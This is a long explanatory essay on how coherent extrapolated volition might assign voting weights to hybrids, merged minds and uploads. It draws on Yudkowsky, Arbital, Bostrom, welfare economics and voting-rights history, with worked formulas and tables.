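# Graded voting weights for partly human beings in aggregated extrapolated volition

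## Extrapolated volition and beings that are only partly human

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should work out what people would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think, and act where their wishes would then agree. It would do this instead of following humanity's literal instructions or a moral code chosen by its programmers.

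Combining the wishes of many beings requires a rule for how much each being counts. For a population of ordinary humans, the obvious rule is one vote each. The rule is less obvious if the population includes a woman whose implant does much of her thinking, a single mind formed from two people, or a scanned brain running on a computer in several copies. There appears to be no complete published scheme for giving such beings a fraction of a vote, or more than one, but the writing on CEV, welfare economics, voting theory and the ethics of moral status contains ideas that could be used to build one.

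### From one person's wish to humanity's

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he believes it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't get him the diamond. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

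A harder case than missing facts is one in which Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, though Fred might need long education and argument before he saw this himself. Extrapolated volition is what a being would want if it knew more, thought longer and were more the person it wished to be. The AI would estimate this using a model of the person, without altering the person's actual brain.

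To extend the method from Fred to humanity, the AI would extrapolate everyone in the *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose volitions it combines. It would model how these people influence one another as they mature, and then look for agreement. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, gives the example that the AI should prevent people from being turned into raw material for paperclips, since nearly everyone would object, but should stay out of the choice of pizza toppings, about which people would go on disagreeing. In both versions the base is the humans now alive, chosen largely for fairness and simplicity. The 2004 paper lets the extrapolated majority decide later whether to admit other beings, such as chimpanzees.

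Coherence, as Yudkowsky defines it, rises with the number of people who actively share a wish and with the strength of their feeling or settled conviction. It falls as more people actively disagree, although opposition counts for less when it is muddled, or self-contradictory. A faint and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. If strengths simply added up, each member of the minority would have to care more than six times as much as each member of the majority. Yudkowsky gives no such arithmetic, but he does require less consensus for preventing something than for steering the future into one narrow course. These rules were provisional. Later in the paper he moves them out of the AI's core design, and would readmit them only if they did not make that design too hard to replace.

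Influence was a matter of degree in CEV from the start, so a being need not have either a full say or none. This gives little support to a discount for being partly human, however. The 10% in the example prevail because they want one particular thing strongly and clearly, and on the next question they may care little and have little influence. A weight of 0.6 for a person with an implant would apply to every question, however clear the person's wish. The 2004 paper leans towards equality on fixed differences of that kind, and holds that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Yudkowsky allows that an extrapolated majority might choose to weight people by wisdom and kindness, but he strongly dislikes the idea as a form of disenfranchisement. He regards programmers who wrote in their own criteria as taking over the world by proxy.

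### What a weight multiplies

A formula makes the question sharper. Number the beings in the base from 1 to n. Let uᵢ(x) stand for how strongly the extrapolated volition of being i favours outcome x, and let wᵢ be that being's weight. The AI then chooses the outcome x that maximises

Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

This is the standard weighted sum of welfare economics, applied to CEV; Yudkowsky does not write it down. Its best-known justification is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Suppose that each individual, and a planner who decides on their behalf, ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever all the individuals are. Then the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*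 (2026) gives a self-contained proof and needs further conditions to make the weights equal and positive. The basic theorem therefore allows a weight of 0.4 for a being with an implant as well as a weight of 1. It also does not settle how to compare uᵢ between minds, because a utility function is unique only up to a change of scale and zero point (*Measure of Morality*, 2025).

CEV would produce no action on some questions where the formula still picks a winner, so we also need to define what a weight means under other aggregation rules, the procedures that turn many weighted volitions into one result. Suppose there are two unmodified humans, each with weight 1, and one hybrid, a being that thinks partly with a human brain and partly with artificial parts. Each human slightly prefers outcome x to outcome y, by 0.2 on an agreed scale, and the hybrid prefers y by 0.6.

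In a sum, the weight multiplies the strength of the preference. At full weight the hybrid's preference wins, 0.6 against 0.4. At half weight its 0.6 becomes 0.3 and x wins, as it does at any weight below two thirds. In a majority vote, the weight multiplies the ballot and the strength of the preference doesn't count, so x wins by 2 to 1 when the hybrid has full weight and by 2 to 0.5 when it has half.

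Random dictatorship is a lottery that turns the weight into a probability. In the version that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses, it draws one individual with a probability equal to that individual's weight (the weights must add up to 1) and carries out what that individual most wants. The hybrid's chance of getting y is one in three at full weight and one in five (0.5 out of 2.5) at half weight. Nobody gains by misreporting a preference under this rule. But whatever the weights, there are populations for which the lottery secures only a tiny fraction of the available welfare. For example, it can pass over a compromise that everyone likes but that is nobody's first choice.

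When the beings bargain, each one's weight acts as its bargaining power. The weighted version of John Nash's bargaining solution takes each party's gain over what it would get if talks failed, raises that gain to the power wᵢ, and picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the results. Suppose our three beings are dividing a fixed stock of resources, each values its share in proportion to the share's size, and all get nothing without a deal. Each gets a third if their weights are equal. If the hybrid has half the weight of each of the others, it gets 20% and they get 40% each.

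A group with a small voting weight can still have a large influence, depending on what happens if negotiations fail. Arbital records Thomas Cederborg's objection to bargains in which a randomly chosen dictator decides the outcome if no agreement is reached. If 1% of the population sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell were a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good, the 1% could demand control of the whole future in return for not creating it.

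### Membership, weight and welfare

Whether a being belongs in the base is a separate question from how much it counts there. According to Baum (2020), the designers of any AI meant to act on society's combined views have to settle *standing* (whose views go in), *measurement* (how to find out what those views are) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). In these terms, membership of the base is a matter of standing, and the weights are part of aggregation.

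A being's voting weight is separate from how much its welfare matters, so giving a hybrid a weight of 0.6 would not mean that its pain matters 60% as much as anyone else's. Arbital leaves non-human mammals out of the base but still expects CEV to protect them, because some humans care a great deal about animals and few would gain much from hurting them in a world with a superintelligence. A pig could therefore have a weight of 0 and still have a very good life. Few people would say that a baby's welfare matters less than an adult's, yet Yudkowsky doubts that extrapolating a baby's volition by itself would lead to anything adults would recognise as growing up.

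In practice the two are harder to keep apart. As the philosopher Adrià Moret explains in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the interests of beings outside the base count only as far as those inside happen to care about them. Moret compares this with a CEV that extrapolated only men, or only the chief executive of the laboratory that built the AI. Such a process might treat everybody else well, but nobody else would want to rely on it. Moret's alternative, Sentientist CEV, puts every sentient being in the base, including future ones once they exist, and requires only a non-negligible chance of sentience. That would admit almost any imaginable hybrid or upload. This argument is about membership and does not by itself yield a number for w, but the same worry applies to low weights, because a being with a weight of 0.1 depends on the goodwill of others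 nearly as much as a being with no weight.

Unequal weights have precedents in this literature. Arbital describes a safeguard in which the people who contributed to building the AI, weighted by their contributions, get a single yes-or-no vote on the outcome of everyone's CEV. A reader's comment on the same page lists other schemes that someone might defend, including weighting people by their present influence in the world and giving equal weight to every human who has ever lived. These proposals weight people by their contributions or influence, or extend the base to new groups, but none weights a being by how human it is.

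### Bostrom's questions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closest to that issue in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage on who belongs in the extrapolation base. He observes that answering "everybody" only raises more questions. He asks about what he calls marginal persons (embryos and fetuses, brain-dead patients, and people with severe dementia or in a permanent vegetative state), as well as the dead, the not yet born, higher animals, extraterrestrials and digital minds. He also asks whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient should get its own weight, and whether that weight should equal that of a normal person's whole brain.

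The last question is the only one in the passage about the size of a weight. A split-brain patient has had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes the result as two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences, attention and control of movement. If this is right and each mind has a weight of 1, the operation doubles the patient's say in the future of the world. Giving each mind half a vote would keep the total at 1. A rule based on the amount of brain tissue would also give each mind half a vote, but it would halve the vote of someone who had lost one hemisphere to disease, which few people would accept.

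Bostrom leaves the puzzle open, but he mentions a way to start without solving it. The AI could extrapolate the volitions of only the adults alive when it comes into existence, then use the result to determine whether to enlarge the base. He suggests that the exact boundary may not matter much because the marginal cases are few. But he also warns that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority inside the base could block protection for animals or digital minds outside it.

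The claim that marginal cases are few is sound for fetuses and split-brain patients, but it looks much weaker for the partly human beings discussed here. Implants that aid thinking might spread to most of the population if they worked well. Uploads could multiply even faster. Sotala and Valpola cite a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson in which copies of a single upload make up a large part of a profession.

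### Four cases

Four imaginary beings bring out the difficulties.

- Case A is an unmodified human: a biological person without cognitive enhancement, copying or merging, who serves as the reference point with a weight of 1.
- Case B is a hybrid, a human whose implant performs 40% of the operations in their thinking.
- Case C is a merged being, one mind that came about when two people joined their brains.
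- Case D is an upload, a dead person's mind in the form of software, running as two copies.

Sotala and Valpola treat Case C as the split-brain operation in reverse. They define a coalesced mind as the result of two or more separate minds merging, through connections like those already inside each brain, until anything one of them can consciously recall is available to the others. Minds could also merge to a lesser degree, down to a light link that passes information only occasionally.

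The most direct route would be to wire two brains together. Based on the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres, Sotala and Valpola estimate that this would take at least millions of connections. The devices they surveyed in 2012 fell short by several orders of magnitude. A 96-electrode array let a person control a robotic hand by thought, and cochlear implants had 16 to 22 electrodes. Sotala and Valpola expect that wiring two brains together would produce a single stream of conscious thought with access to the knowledge of both. Cutting the wires would probably leave two minds again.

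A second route uses an *exocortex*, an artificial extension of the brain that interacts with the cortex as the cortex's own parts interact with one another. The argument that this is possible relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. In this theory, areas of the cortex represent rival interpretations of what is going on, and signals from neighbouring areas favour some over others until much of the cortex represents the same thing. A device that followed the same rules and had enough connections could take part in this competition. Brain and device would have to learn each other's signals, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more probably months or years. Two people who each had an exocortex could then link the devices. This design might support several streams of conscious thought that draw on one shared memory, in which case it would be unclear how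 many minds there were to weigh, though Case C stipulates one.

The remaining method is to upload both people first and add the connections in software, where linking Albert's neurons to Bob's need be no harder than linking neurons within Albert's own brain. The paper explicitly omits most of the engineering, so it supports little more than the claim that merging is possible in principle.

Merging also makes it unclear who the resulting being is. Sotala and Valpola call the being formed when Albert and Bob merge "Albob". On some theories that ground personal identity in psychological continuity, Albob is both men, which suggests a weight of 2. On others, a person can be continuous with only one predecessor, so Albob is somebody new, and Albert and Bob no longer exist. That suggests a weight of 1, or 0 if the base consists of the people who were alive on some earlier date.

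The exocortex also connects the other cases. Someone who had shifted a large part of their brain's work onto the device would be what Sotala and Valpola call a partial upload, which is roughly case B. As the biological brain aged and failed, the device could take over the rest, until the person existed only in the device and could be copied. Sotala and Valpola doubt that the person would feel these changes, because people are not aware of where in the brain their thinking happens. A person might pass from case A through case B to something like case D without noticing a boundary. A rule that allowed only weights of 1 or 0 would have to draw a line somewhere along that path, which is perhaps the best reason to take fractional weights seriously.

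Case D might also involve destroying the original brain. Most of the uploading methods that Sotala and Valpola review would cut the brain into thin slices and scan them. The original person would then be dead by any ordinary standard, and a base of living humans would exclude them, even though two running minds would each remember having been that person.

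## Giving every living human one equal weight

One way to deal with partly human beings is to avoid fractional weights. Every human alive when the AI starts gets a weight of 1, everything else gets 0, and the extrapolated volitions of those humans decide whether to change the arrangement. Yudkowsky took this position in 2004, and the Arbital page, which he and other editors last updated in August 2023, keeps the same base. Neither text discusses people with thinking implants, so applying their arguments to hybrids takes a further step.

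### A line that people can agree on in advance

Much of Yudkowsky's case for equal weights is about not giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting rules before it exists. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky would delete the adviser's own name from any advice about what the AI should do, leaving only general principles. He then imagines that al-Qaeda's programmers are building the AI. He would want them to extrapolate everyone's volition, and he expects that they would advise him to do the same if he were building it, since they could not hope to persuade him to extrapolate only Muslims.

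Giving hybrids a weight of 0.5 passes the first test because the rule names no particular person. It does badly on the second, because an unmodified programmer might recommend the rule to other unmodified programmers but would not want a team of hybrids to halve the weight of everyone without an implant.

Arbital adds that living humanity is a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it. Alice has no good way to persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition and ignore Bob's, unless Carol expects to agree with Alice more often than with Bob. Extrapolating everyone's volition is the obvious choice, and people can agree to it before anyone knows what the AI will conclude.

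The Arbital page excludes nonhuman mammals because they do not sponsor the project and cannot withdraw their support from it. It excludes the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, because they cannot object. Very young children and uncontacted tribes cannot object either, but the page includes them because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead.

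Another argument for leaving mammals out at the start is that human volitions can correct the omission if it is a mistake. If including mammals is the mistake, the animals' volitions might outvote the humans' and make it permanent. Arbital concedes that the people who build the AI could use the same reasoning to justify extrapolating only themselves and trusting their own volitions to be generous to everyone else. The page rejects that step on political grounds, because the rest of humanity, unlike animals, can protest.

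On this reasoning, hybrids belong in the group that gets a full vote. People with implants would pay taxes and vote in elections, and some would probably work on the AI. They could object to a reduced weight as strongly as anyone else. A fraction would also be harder to agree on than a whole number, because someone who proposes 0.6 has to explain why not 0.5 or 0.7.

A commenter on the page doubts that equal weight is a strong Schelling point. The commenter's alternatives include weighting by influence, counting the dead, giving equal weight to every creature that could plausibly be extrapolated, and giving weight to people who would have existed in future generations. If the aim is cooperation, the commenter argues, the natural approach is to give each person just enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights instead drastically cut the influence of almost every researcher,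 investor and regulator, the people best placed to obstruct the project. The commenter compares the choice of weights to that of a new world dictator who wants to be fair and could either redistribute all resources equally or leave them where they are. People would have justified complaints about either choice.

The commenter accepts that a superintelligence will create so much wealth that people who just want happy, normal lives need not care about their shares. But many people also have wishes about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for resources however large the total. Someone replying to the comment points to sections since added to the page and predicts that they will not satisfy the commenter, and they probably shouldn't. The objection shows that equal weight is not uniquely obvious, but it does not support giving people less weight for having an implant.

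### The charge of disenfranchisement

Yudkowsky objects that weighting people by wisdom and kindness "smacks of disenfranchisement." He also argues that the AI needs a definition of wisdom before it can give wise people more weight, and that this definition has to come from somebody's judgment. He illustrates the problem with a nonsense word, saying you cannot ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. In his scheme, a majority of extrapolated volitions would have to settle the definition first, and everyone's vote would count the same at that stage. If people as they are now are not good enough to decide, he would extrapolate all of them further.

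A discount based on humanness has the same difficulty. Somebody has to define which kinds of thinking count as human before anyone can apply the discount. Letting everyone vote equally on the definition means starting from equal weights, while letting only unmodified humans vote denies hybrids a say on the question that matters most to them.

History gives further reason to be suspicious of graded weights. In *Human Enhancements and Voting*, the legal scholar Blodgett-Ford (2021) considers how voting law, mainly in the United States, might treat people who have modified their bodies or minds. Blodgett-Ford distinguishes moderate enhancements, which leave others in no doubt that the person is human, from extreme ones, such as a human brain in a robot body. Blodgett-Ford expects lawmakers to treat people with extreme enhancements much as they treated earlier groups they saw as lesser. After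 the Civil War, some states required voters to pass literacy tests but exempted anyone descended from a man who could vote before 1867, which in practice kept Black citizens from voting. Even Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who campaigned for women's suffrage, argued that educated white women deserved the vote more than "ignorant" men.

Blodgett-Ford concludes that people who have ranked one group above another tend to go on to rank individuals within each group, and that the trait they value most is usually one they have themselves. Unmodified humans might therefore come to regret the precedent of ranking. If enhancement became normal, officials might offer voting by neural implant, print ballot questions too long for an ordinary reader, or adopt a language that only enhanced people could speak. An enhanced majority could also use a reasoning test to take the vote from everyone else.

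However, Blodgett-Ford's argument counts against restricting the vote to living humans as well as against giving some beings less weight. The article proposes extending the voting clause in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to all "beings", which would include anything living or conscious, with representatives voting for those that cannot. Blodgett-Ford considers limiting the vote to beings who were once human or descend from humans, but rejects this because it resembles the exemption for descendants of earlier voters. Blodgett-Ford also argues that a voting system is illegitimate if the people it governs had no part in designing it. That would count against any team of programmers that chose the extrapolation base by itself, even if it chose equal weights.

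The historical cases show that people in power have often misused grading and defended it with false claims about other people's abilities. These cases are less helpful when a being raises a real problem of counting. For example, someone who asks whether copying an upload should give it a second vote need not doubt its intelligence.

### Equality above a threshold

Political philosophers face a related problem about ordinary humans, which Floris (2023) calls the variations objection in *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*. If people have moral status because of a capacity such as reason, and they have that capacity to different degrees, why should we treat them as equals?

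One common answer is that equality rests on a *range property*, an all-or-nothing property that a being has if its graded properties fall within a certain range. The philosopher John Rawls introduced the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the example of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. For Rawls, the relevant property is the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. Everyone who has enough of this capacity is entitled to equal justice, and having more of it doesn't entitle anyone to more.

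In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Ian Carter (2011) argues for stopping at the threshold because respecting people requires treating them as opaque, attending only to their outward features as agents. This is a reply to the objection that the threshold is a convenient fiction and that the graded capacities beneath it are what really matter. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) adds that we need not deny that these graded properties exist. He argues that society constructs a person's status and should base it on the range property, not directly on the degrees beneath.

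On Carter's view, the implant's 40% share of the work in case B does not affect the person's weight, because that share concerns only what goes on inside them. It makes no difference to whether they can pursue a life of their own and deal fairly with others.

This argument fits CEV awkwardly, because the AI might work from a complete readout of each person's brain rather than treat people as opaque. One way to reconcile the two is to let the AI use the readout to find out what the hybrid wants, but not to decide how much the hybrid counts. That seems workable, though Carter did not propose it and might well object to the readout itself.

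A range property also sets a different boundary than being a living human does. An upload could have a conception of its good and a sense of justice as fully as case A does, while a six-month-old baby has neither yet and must qualify through its potential. The argument therefore supports equal weights more than it supports confining them to living humans. Its drawback is a jump at the threshold, where a slight difference in capacity can separate a full vote from none. Yudkowsky briefly imagines a gentler arrangement, in which humanity defines a range of acceptable mental states and requires any mind outside the range to grow into it.

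### Power in proportion to stakes

Some philosophers reject equal votes without wanting to rank people. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, meaning how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests. They understand interests as human flourishing, so feeling strongly is not enough to earn extra power. On their view, votes should be equal only when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is true of most general elections.

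Part of their case rests on respect and autonomy. A nation that votes on a village's local affairs treats all its citizens equally, but it shows each of them less respect than it would by letting the villagers decide. They also offer a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well person i's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that rises less steeply as people become better off, so that a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. In a vote between x and y, give person i a weight of

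|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests, the option with the larger total of f(Iᵢ) wins. The votes for x add up to the gains from choosing it and the votes against add up to the losses, so x wins exactly when the gains are larger.

In the earlier example, two humans each prefer x by 0.2 and a hybrid prefers y by 0.6. If these numbers measure their stakes, weighting votes in proportion to stakes lets the hybrid defeat the human majority by 0.6 to 0.4. The weighted sum at equal weights gives the same result.

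Because of this agreement, the principle supports fractional weights less than it first appears to. In a sum, uᵢ already reflects the size of a being's stake, to the extent that the AI uses uᵢ to measure interests. Setting wᵢ in proportion to the stake as well would count it twice, and the hybrid would win by 0.36 to 0.08. Only a rule that ignores the size of a preference, such as majority voting, needs unequal weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that their scheme still needs a vote because officials may know roughly how much is at stake for people without knowing which option they favour, but an AI that had extrapolated everyone would know both.

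A permanent discount fits the principle even less well. The theorem requires a separate weight for each person and each pair of options, and the hybrid's weight will sometimes be the largest. If the choice is whether to cut power to thinking implants, for example, the person in case B could lose 40% of their thinking, while their unmodified neighbours would lose nothing.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also reject the philosopher John Stuart Mill's proposal to give every educated person several votes, arguing that expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. Experts may still influence the result by persuading others. CEV allows for this because the AI models how people would affect one another as they mature. An enhanced hybrid with better arguments could therefore win people over without a weight above 1.

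Brighouse and Fleurbaey set a threshold for moral competence, which they take to include the ability to recognise and promote one's own interests. Everyone above it counts equally for a given stake, partly because officials have no publicly acceptable way to measure differences in competence and partly because an official label of inferiority would itself do harm. Below the threshold, a person holds power in proportion to their competence, and a trustee who is likely to understand their interests holds the rest. Someone with a competence of 0.6 would cast 0.6 of a vote and the trustee would cast 0.4. If the person were instead given a weight of 0.6 with no trustee, the other 0.4 would disappear and their interests would have less voting power behind them.

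Supporters of unequal votes disagree about which measure should set the weights. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also base vote weights on personal autonomy, but they raise serious objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion and defend a different one. Such disputes strengthen the practical case for equal weights, at least as a starting point.

### Whether a later vote would correct the weights

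Mistakes in the starting weights can last, because those weights can decide the vote on whether to change them. This makes the equal rule harder to accept. In an invented example, three unmodified humans want hybrids to have a weight of 0.5, four hybrids want a weight of 1, and a weighted majority decides. If hybrids start at 0.5, their four votes count as 2, so they lose by 3 to 2 and their weight stays at 0.5. If they start at 1, they win by 4 to 3 and their weight stays at 1.

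With h humans and k hybrids who each start with a weight of w, the hybrids win if wk is greater than h. With three humans and four hybrids, the hybrids win if w is greater than 3/4. The table keeps the number of humans at three and varies the number of hybrids.

| Hybrids | If they start at 0.5 | If they start at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lose 3 to 1; weight stays at 0.5 | Lose 3 to 2; weight falls to 0.5 |
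| 4 | Lose 3 to 2; weight stays at 0.5 | Win 4 to 3; weight stays at 1 |
| 7 | Win 3.5 to 3; weight rises to 1 | Win 7 to 3; weight stays at 1 |

The starting weight makes no lasting difference with two hybrids or with seven. It determines the outcome when hybrids outnumber humans, but by less than two to one. A starting weight of 0 is worse, because even a thousand excluded hybrids would have no votes and could be included only if enough of the humans wanted that.

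Requiring more than a bare majority also makes the problem worse. If a change needs two thirds of the weighted vote, neither starting weight changes in any row of the table. Seven hybrids who start at 0.5 have only 54% of the vote, and it would take twelve to raise their own weight. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of inertia. He wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the starting rules completely, because if a system requires compromise on everything, removing that requirement also takes a compromise.

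The example assumes that everybody votes with their own group, even after extrapolation. This is pessimistic, since extrapolation is meant to find out what people would want if they knew more and thought more.

At a starting weight of 0.5, the hybrids' four votes count as 2, so they would win by 3 to 2 if just one of the three humans came to think that hybrids deserve full weight. In a large population with the same proportions, slightly more than one in six humans would have to change their minds. Persuasion could also work the other way. If hybrids started at a weight of 1, slightly more than one in eight of them would have to accept the lower weight for it to pass.

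Real electorates have both extended and withdrawn the vote. American state legislatures elected mostly by men ratified the 1920 amendment that barred states from denying women the vote. According to Blodgett-Ford, Canada gave the vote in 1886 to some indigenous men it deemed "civilized", then took it away in 1898 from everyone "of Indian blood".

Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting rules might lead to different final rules, each best by its own standard, as long as the result is a good place to live. He also considers it a real possibility that 80% of humanity, if it formed one bloc, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declines to prohibit this, because programmers who did so would be imposing their own views. A hybrid minority that starts with equal weight could therefore lose it in the first vote.

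Arbital's later safeguard goes a little further. If the project's contributors reject the outcome, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of anyone's decision-making that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. That might remove the votes of a ruthless majority, but a majority that cared about hybrids and sincerely thought they should count for half would keep its votes.

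Yudkowsky also prefers starting rules that people can later abandon. This counts against a weight of 0, because excluded beings cannot vote to end their exclusion. It does not clearly favour a weight of 1 over 0.5, because a group that enters at full weight and in large numbers can make its position permanent. Arbital raises this concern about mammals, and it would also apply to uploads that can copy themselves.

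### The weights in the four cases

Case A, the unmodified human, gets a weight of 1. Case B also gets 1 if the person was alive when the AI started, whatever share of their thinking the implant does. The difficulty is that if the biological brain later fails and the device takes over, a strict reading would cut the person's weight from 1 to 0 at biological death, even if they noticed no change.

Case C has no clear answer, because the rule assumes one mind per living body. If two people wire their brains together and both bodies are alive, counting bodies gives 2 and counting minds gives 1. Blodgett-Ford leaves the same question open for a "hivemind" of linked humans, which might get no vote, one vote, or one for each person in it. A fixed date would settle some cases. If Albert and Bob merged after the AI started, for example, the AI could extrapolate them separately. But a fixed date would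 also give people a reason to time their mergers.

Case D gets 0 if "living human" means a living biological body, unless the electorate later admits uploads. But Arbital's base includes any cryonics patients (people frozen after legal death in the hope of future treatment) who can be revived. If the prospect of revival qualifies them, a dead person whose mind is already running on a computer has at least as good a claim. The rule would then have to specify whether the two copies share one vote or have one each, and neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital gives a way to decide.

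## Weighting by similarity to unmodified humans or by share of biological cognition

Under equal weighting, the implant in case B makes no difference. Someone who thinks it should matter could argue that CEV is meant to carry out human wishes, and that the AI extrapolates each person's volition as evidence of what those wishes are. If an implant does part of someone's thinking, some of what they want may come from the device or the company that programmed it, and that part is weaker evidence of what humans want.

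Nobody appears to have published this argument as a rule for CEV, but elementary statistics gives it a precise form. Suppose the AI wants to estimate a single number that reflects humanity's wishes, such as the fraction of the galaxy to leave untouched. Each unmodified human's volition equals the true value plus a personal deviation with variance σ². A hybrid's volition has the same kind of deviation plus a second one from the device, with variance τ². If the deviations are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate estimate is a weighted average in which an unmodified human has a weight of 1 and the hybrid has a weight of

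w = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

A user whose device adds as much variation as people already have gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose device adds a quarter as much gets 0.8.

This is a valid reason for a fractional weight even if no one thinks less of hybrids, but it applies only if the device distorts what they want. An implant that only does arithmetic might add no distortion, in which case τ² is 0 and w is 1. CEV is also based on what people would want if they knew more, so an implant that supplies knowledge could make its user's present wishes better evidence. And if the AI can tell in which direction a device shifts people's wishes, it can correct for the shift without changing their weight.

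Shared errors are a bigger worry. If a company sold the same implant to a million people and it made all of them slightly fonder of the company, averaging their volitions would not remove the bias, and the company would gain influence over CEV through its customers. But discounting the customers is a poor remedy. If every pair in a group of n beings has deviations with correlation ρ, the group provides only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent beings. Weighted this way, a million hybrids with a correlation of 0.4 would count as two and a half people. Unmodified humans who grew up in the same religion also have correlated wishes, and few people would want to reduce their votes for it. A person's claim to a say rests at least partly on having to live with the result, even if their wishes add little to what the AI already knows. The evidential discount makes most sense as a fallback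 for when the AI cannot separate a device's influence from the person's own change of mind.

Even a fallback needs a measure of how human a being is. One option is to compare its mind with human minds. Another is to work out how much of its thinking happens in biological tissue.

### Distance from a reference human

The idea that beings count to the extent that they resemble us has supporters outside the literature on CEV. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, values other beings insofar as their experience is similar to human experience. It argues that valuing every satisfied goal instead would mean caring about an AI that wants only paperclips, or even an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". It also raises the concern that competition will make post-humans less like people and more like the paperclip maker.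 In CEV, a weight that fell with distance from unmodified humans would offer some protection against this. The extrapolation base could admit strange minds without letting a few of them dominate, and a small change to a mind would reduce its weight only slightly.

To build such a rule, choose some mental features and compare each being with a reference human. Let xᵢⱼ be the value of feature j for being i, let rⱼ be the reference human's value, and let aⱼ be the importance of that feature. The being's distance and weight are then

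dᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ|xᵢⱼ − rⱼ| and wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/t),

where t sets how tolerant the rule is. A being identical to the reference human gets 1, a being at distance t gets 0.37, and a being at distance 2t gets 0.14.

The difficulty is choosing the importances. Suppose the only features are speed of thought and emotional range, the rule measures both in doublings or halvings, and t is 2. Ada, a hybrid, thinks four times as fast as the reference human (two doublings) and has an ordinary emotional range. Ben thinks at ordinary speed, but his implant has halved his emotional range.

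| Importance of speed | Importance of emotional range | Ada's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Ben counts for more in the first row and Ada in the second. They tie when emotional range is exactly twice as important as speed. No measurement of Ada or Ben can show which row is right. People could vote on how important each trait is, but that vote would need weights of its own, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised about defining wisdom.

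The choice of units is easier to defend. The rule could measure each feature in standard deviations among unmodified humans, so that one unit is a typical amount of variation. If a feature is normally distributed, nearly 5% of unmodified humans are at least two standard deviations from the average. With t at 2 and an importance of 1, they would get a weight of 0.37 or less. An average person whose implant moved them half a standard deviation would get 0.78. The rule would therefore penalise being born with an unusual mind far more than a mild enhancement.

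Adding features makes this worse. With 100 independent features of equal importance, a typical unmodified person is about 80 units from the reference human, because almost everybody is unusual in many small ways. About two thirds of people are between 74 and 86 units away. An implant that moves one feature from a typical value to three standard deviations from the average adds only about 2 units, although that is a big change by human standards. The forum post suggests that consciousness might simply be similarity to one's own mind, which leads to a related problem. An American who believed this would have to regard someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than a fellow American, a conclusion the author is very reluctant to accept.

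One repair is to give every unmodified human a weight of 1 and apply the formula only to everyone else. Two people with identical minds could then have different weights. If one was born two standard deviations faster than average and the other reached the same speed with an implant, the first would get 1 and the second 0.37.

A better repair gives a weight of 1 to any being whose features lie within the range found among unmodified humans, and reduces the weight of other beings according to their distance from the edge of that range. This is probably the most defensible similarity rule, because it marks down only beings who are unlike any unmodified human, and most people with mild enhancements would keep a full vote. It still requires deciding how much each feature counts toward the distance for beings outside the range.

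A commenter on the forum post objects to the whole approach, arguing that a species without humour or love could use the same reasoning to dismiss ours as worthless. This objection is stronger against a theory of moral value than against a rule for CEV, because CEV is meant to serve human wishes and does not require judging any other experience worthless.

### Dividing a decision between brain and implant

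Weighting votes by the biological share of thinking never reduces an unmodified person's vote, however unusual the person, because a biological brain does all of that person's thinking. It also has a simple rationale. If a human wish is one that a human brain forms, then the human share of a hybrid's wish is the part the brain contributed.

Today's brain implants mostly help people express wishes they already have. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. The device turned his attempts to speak into text at an average of 56 words a minute.

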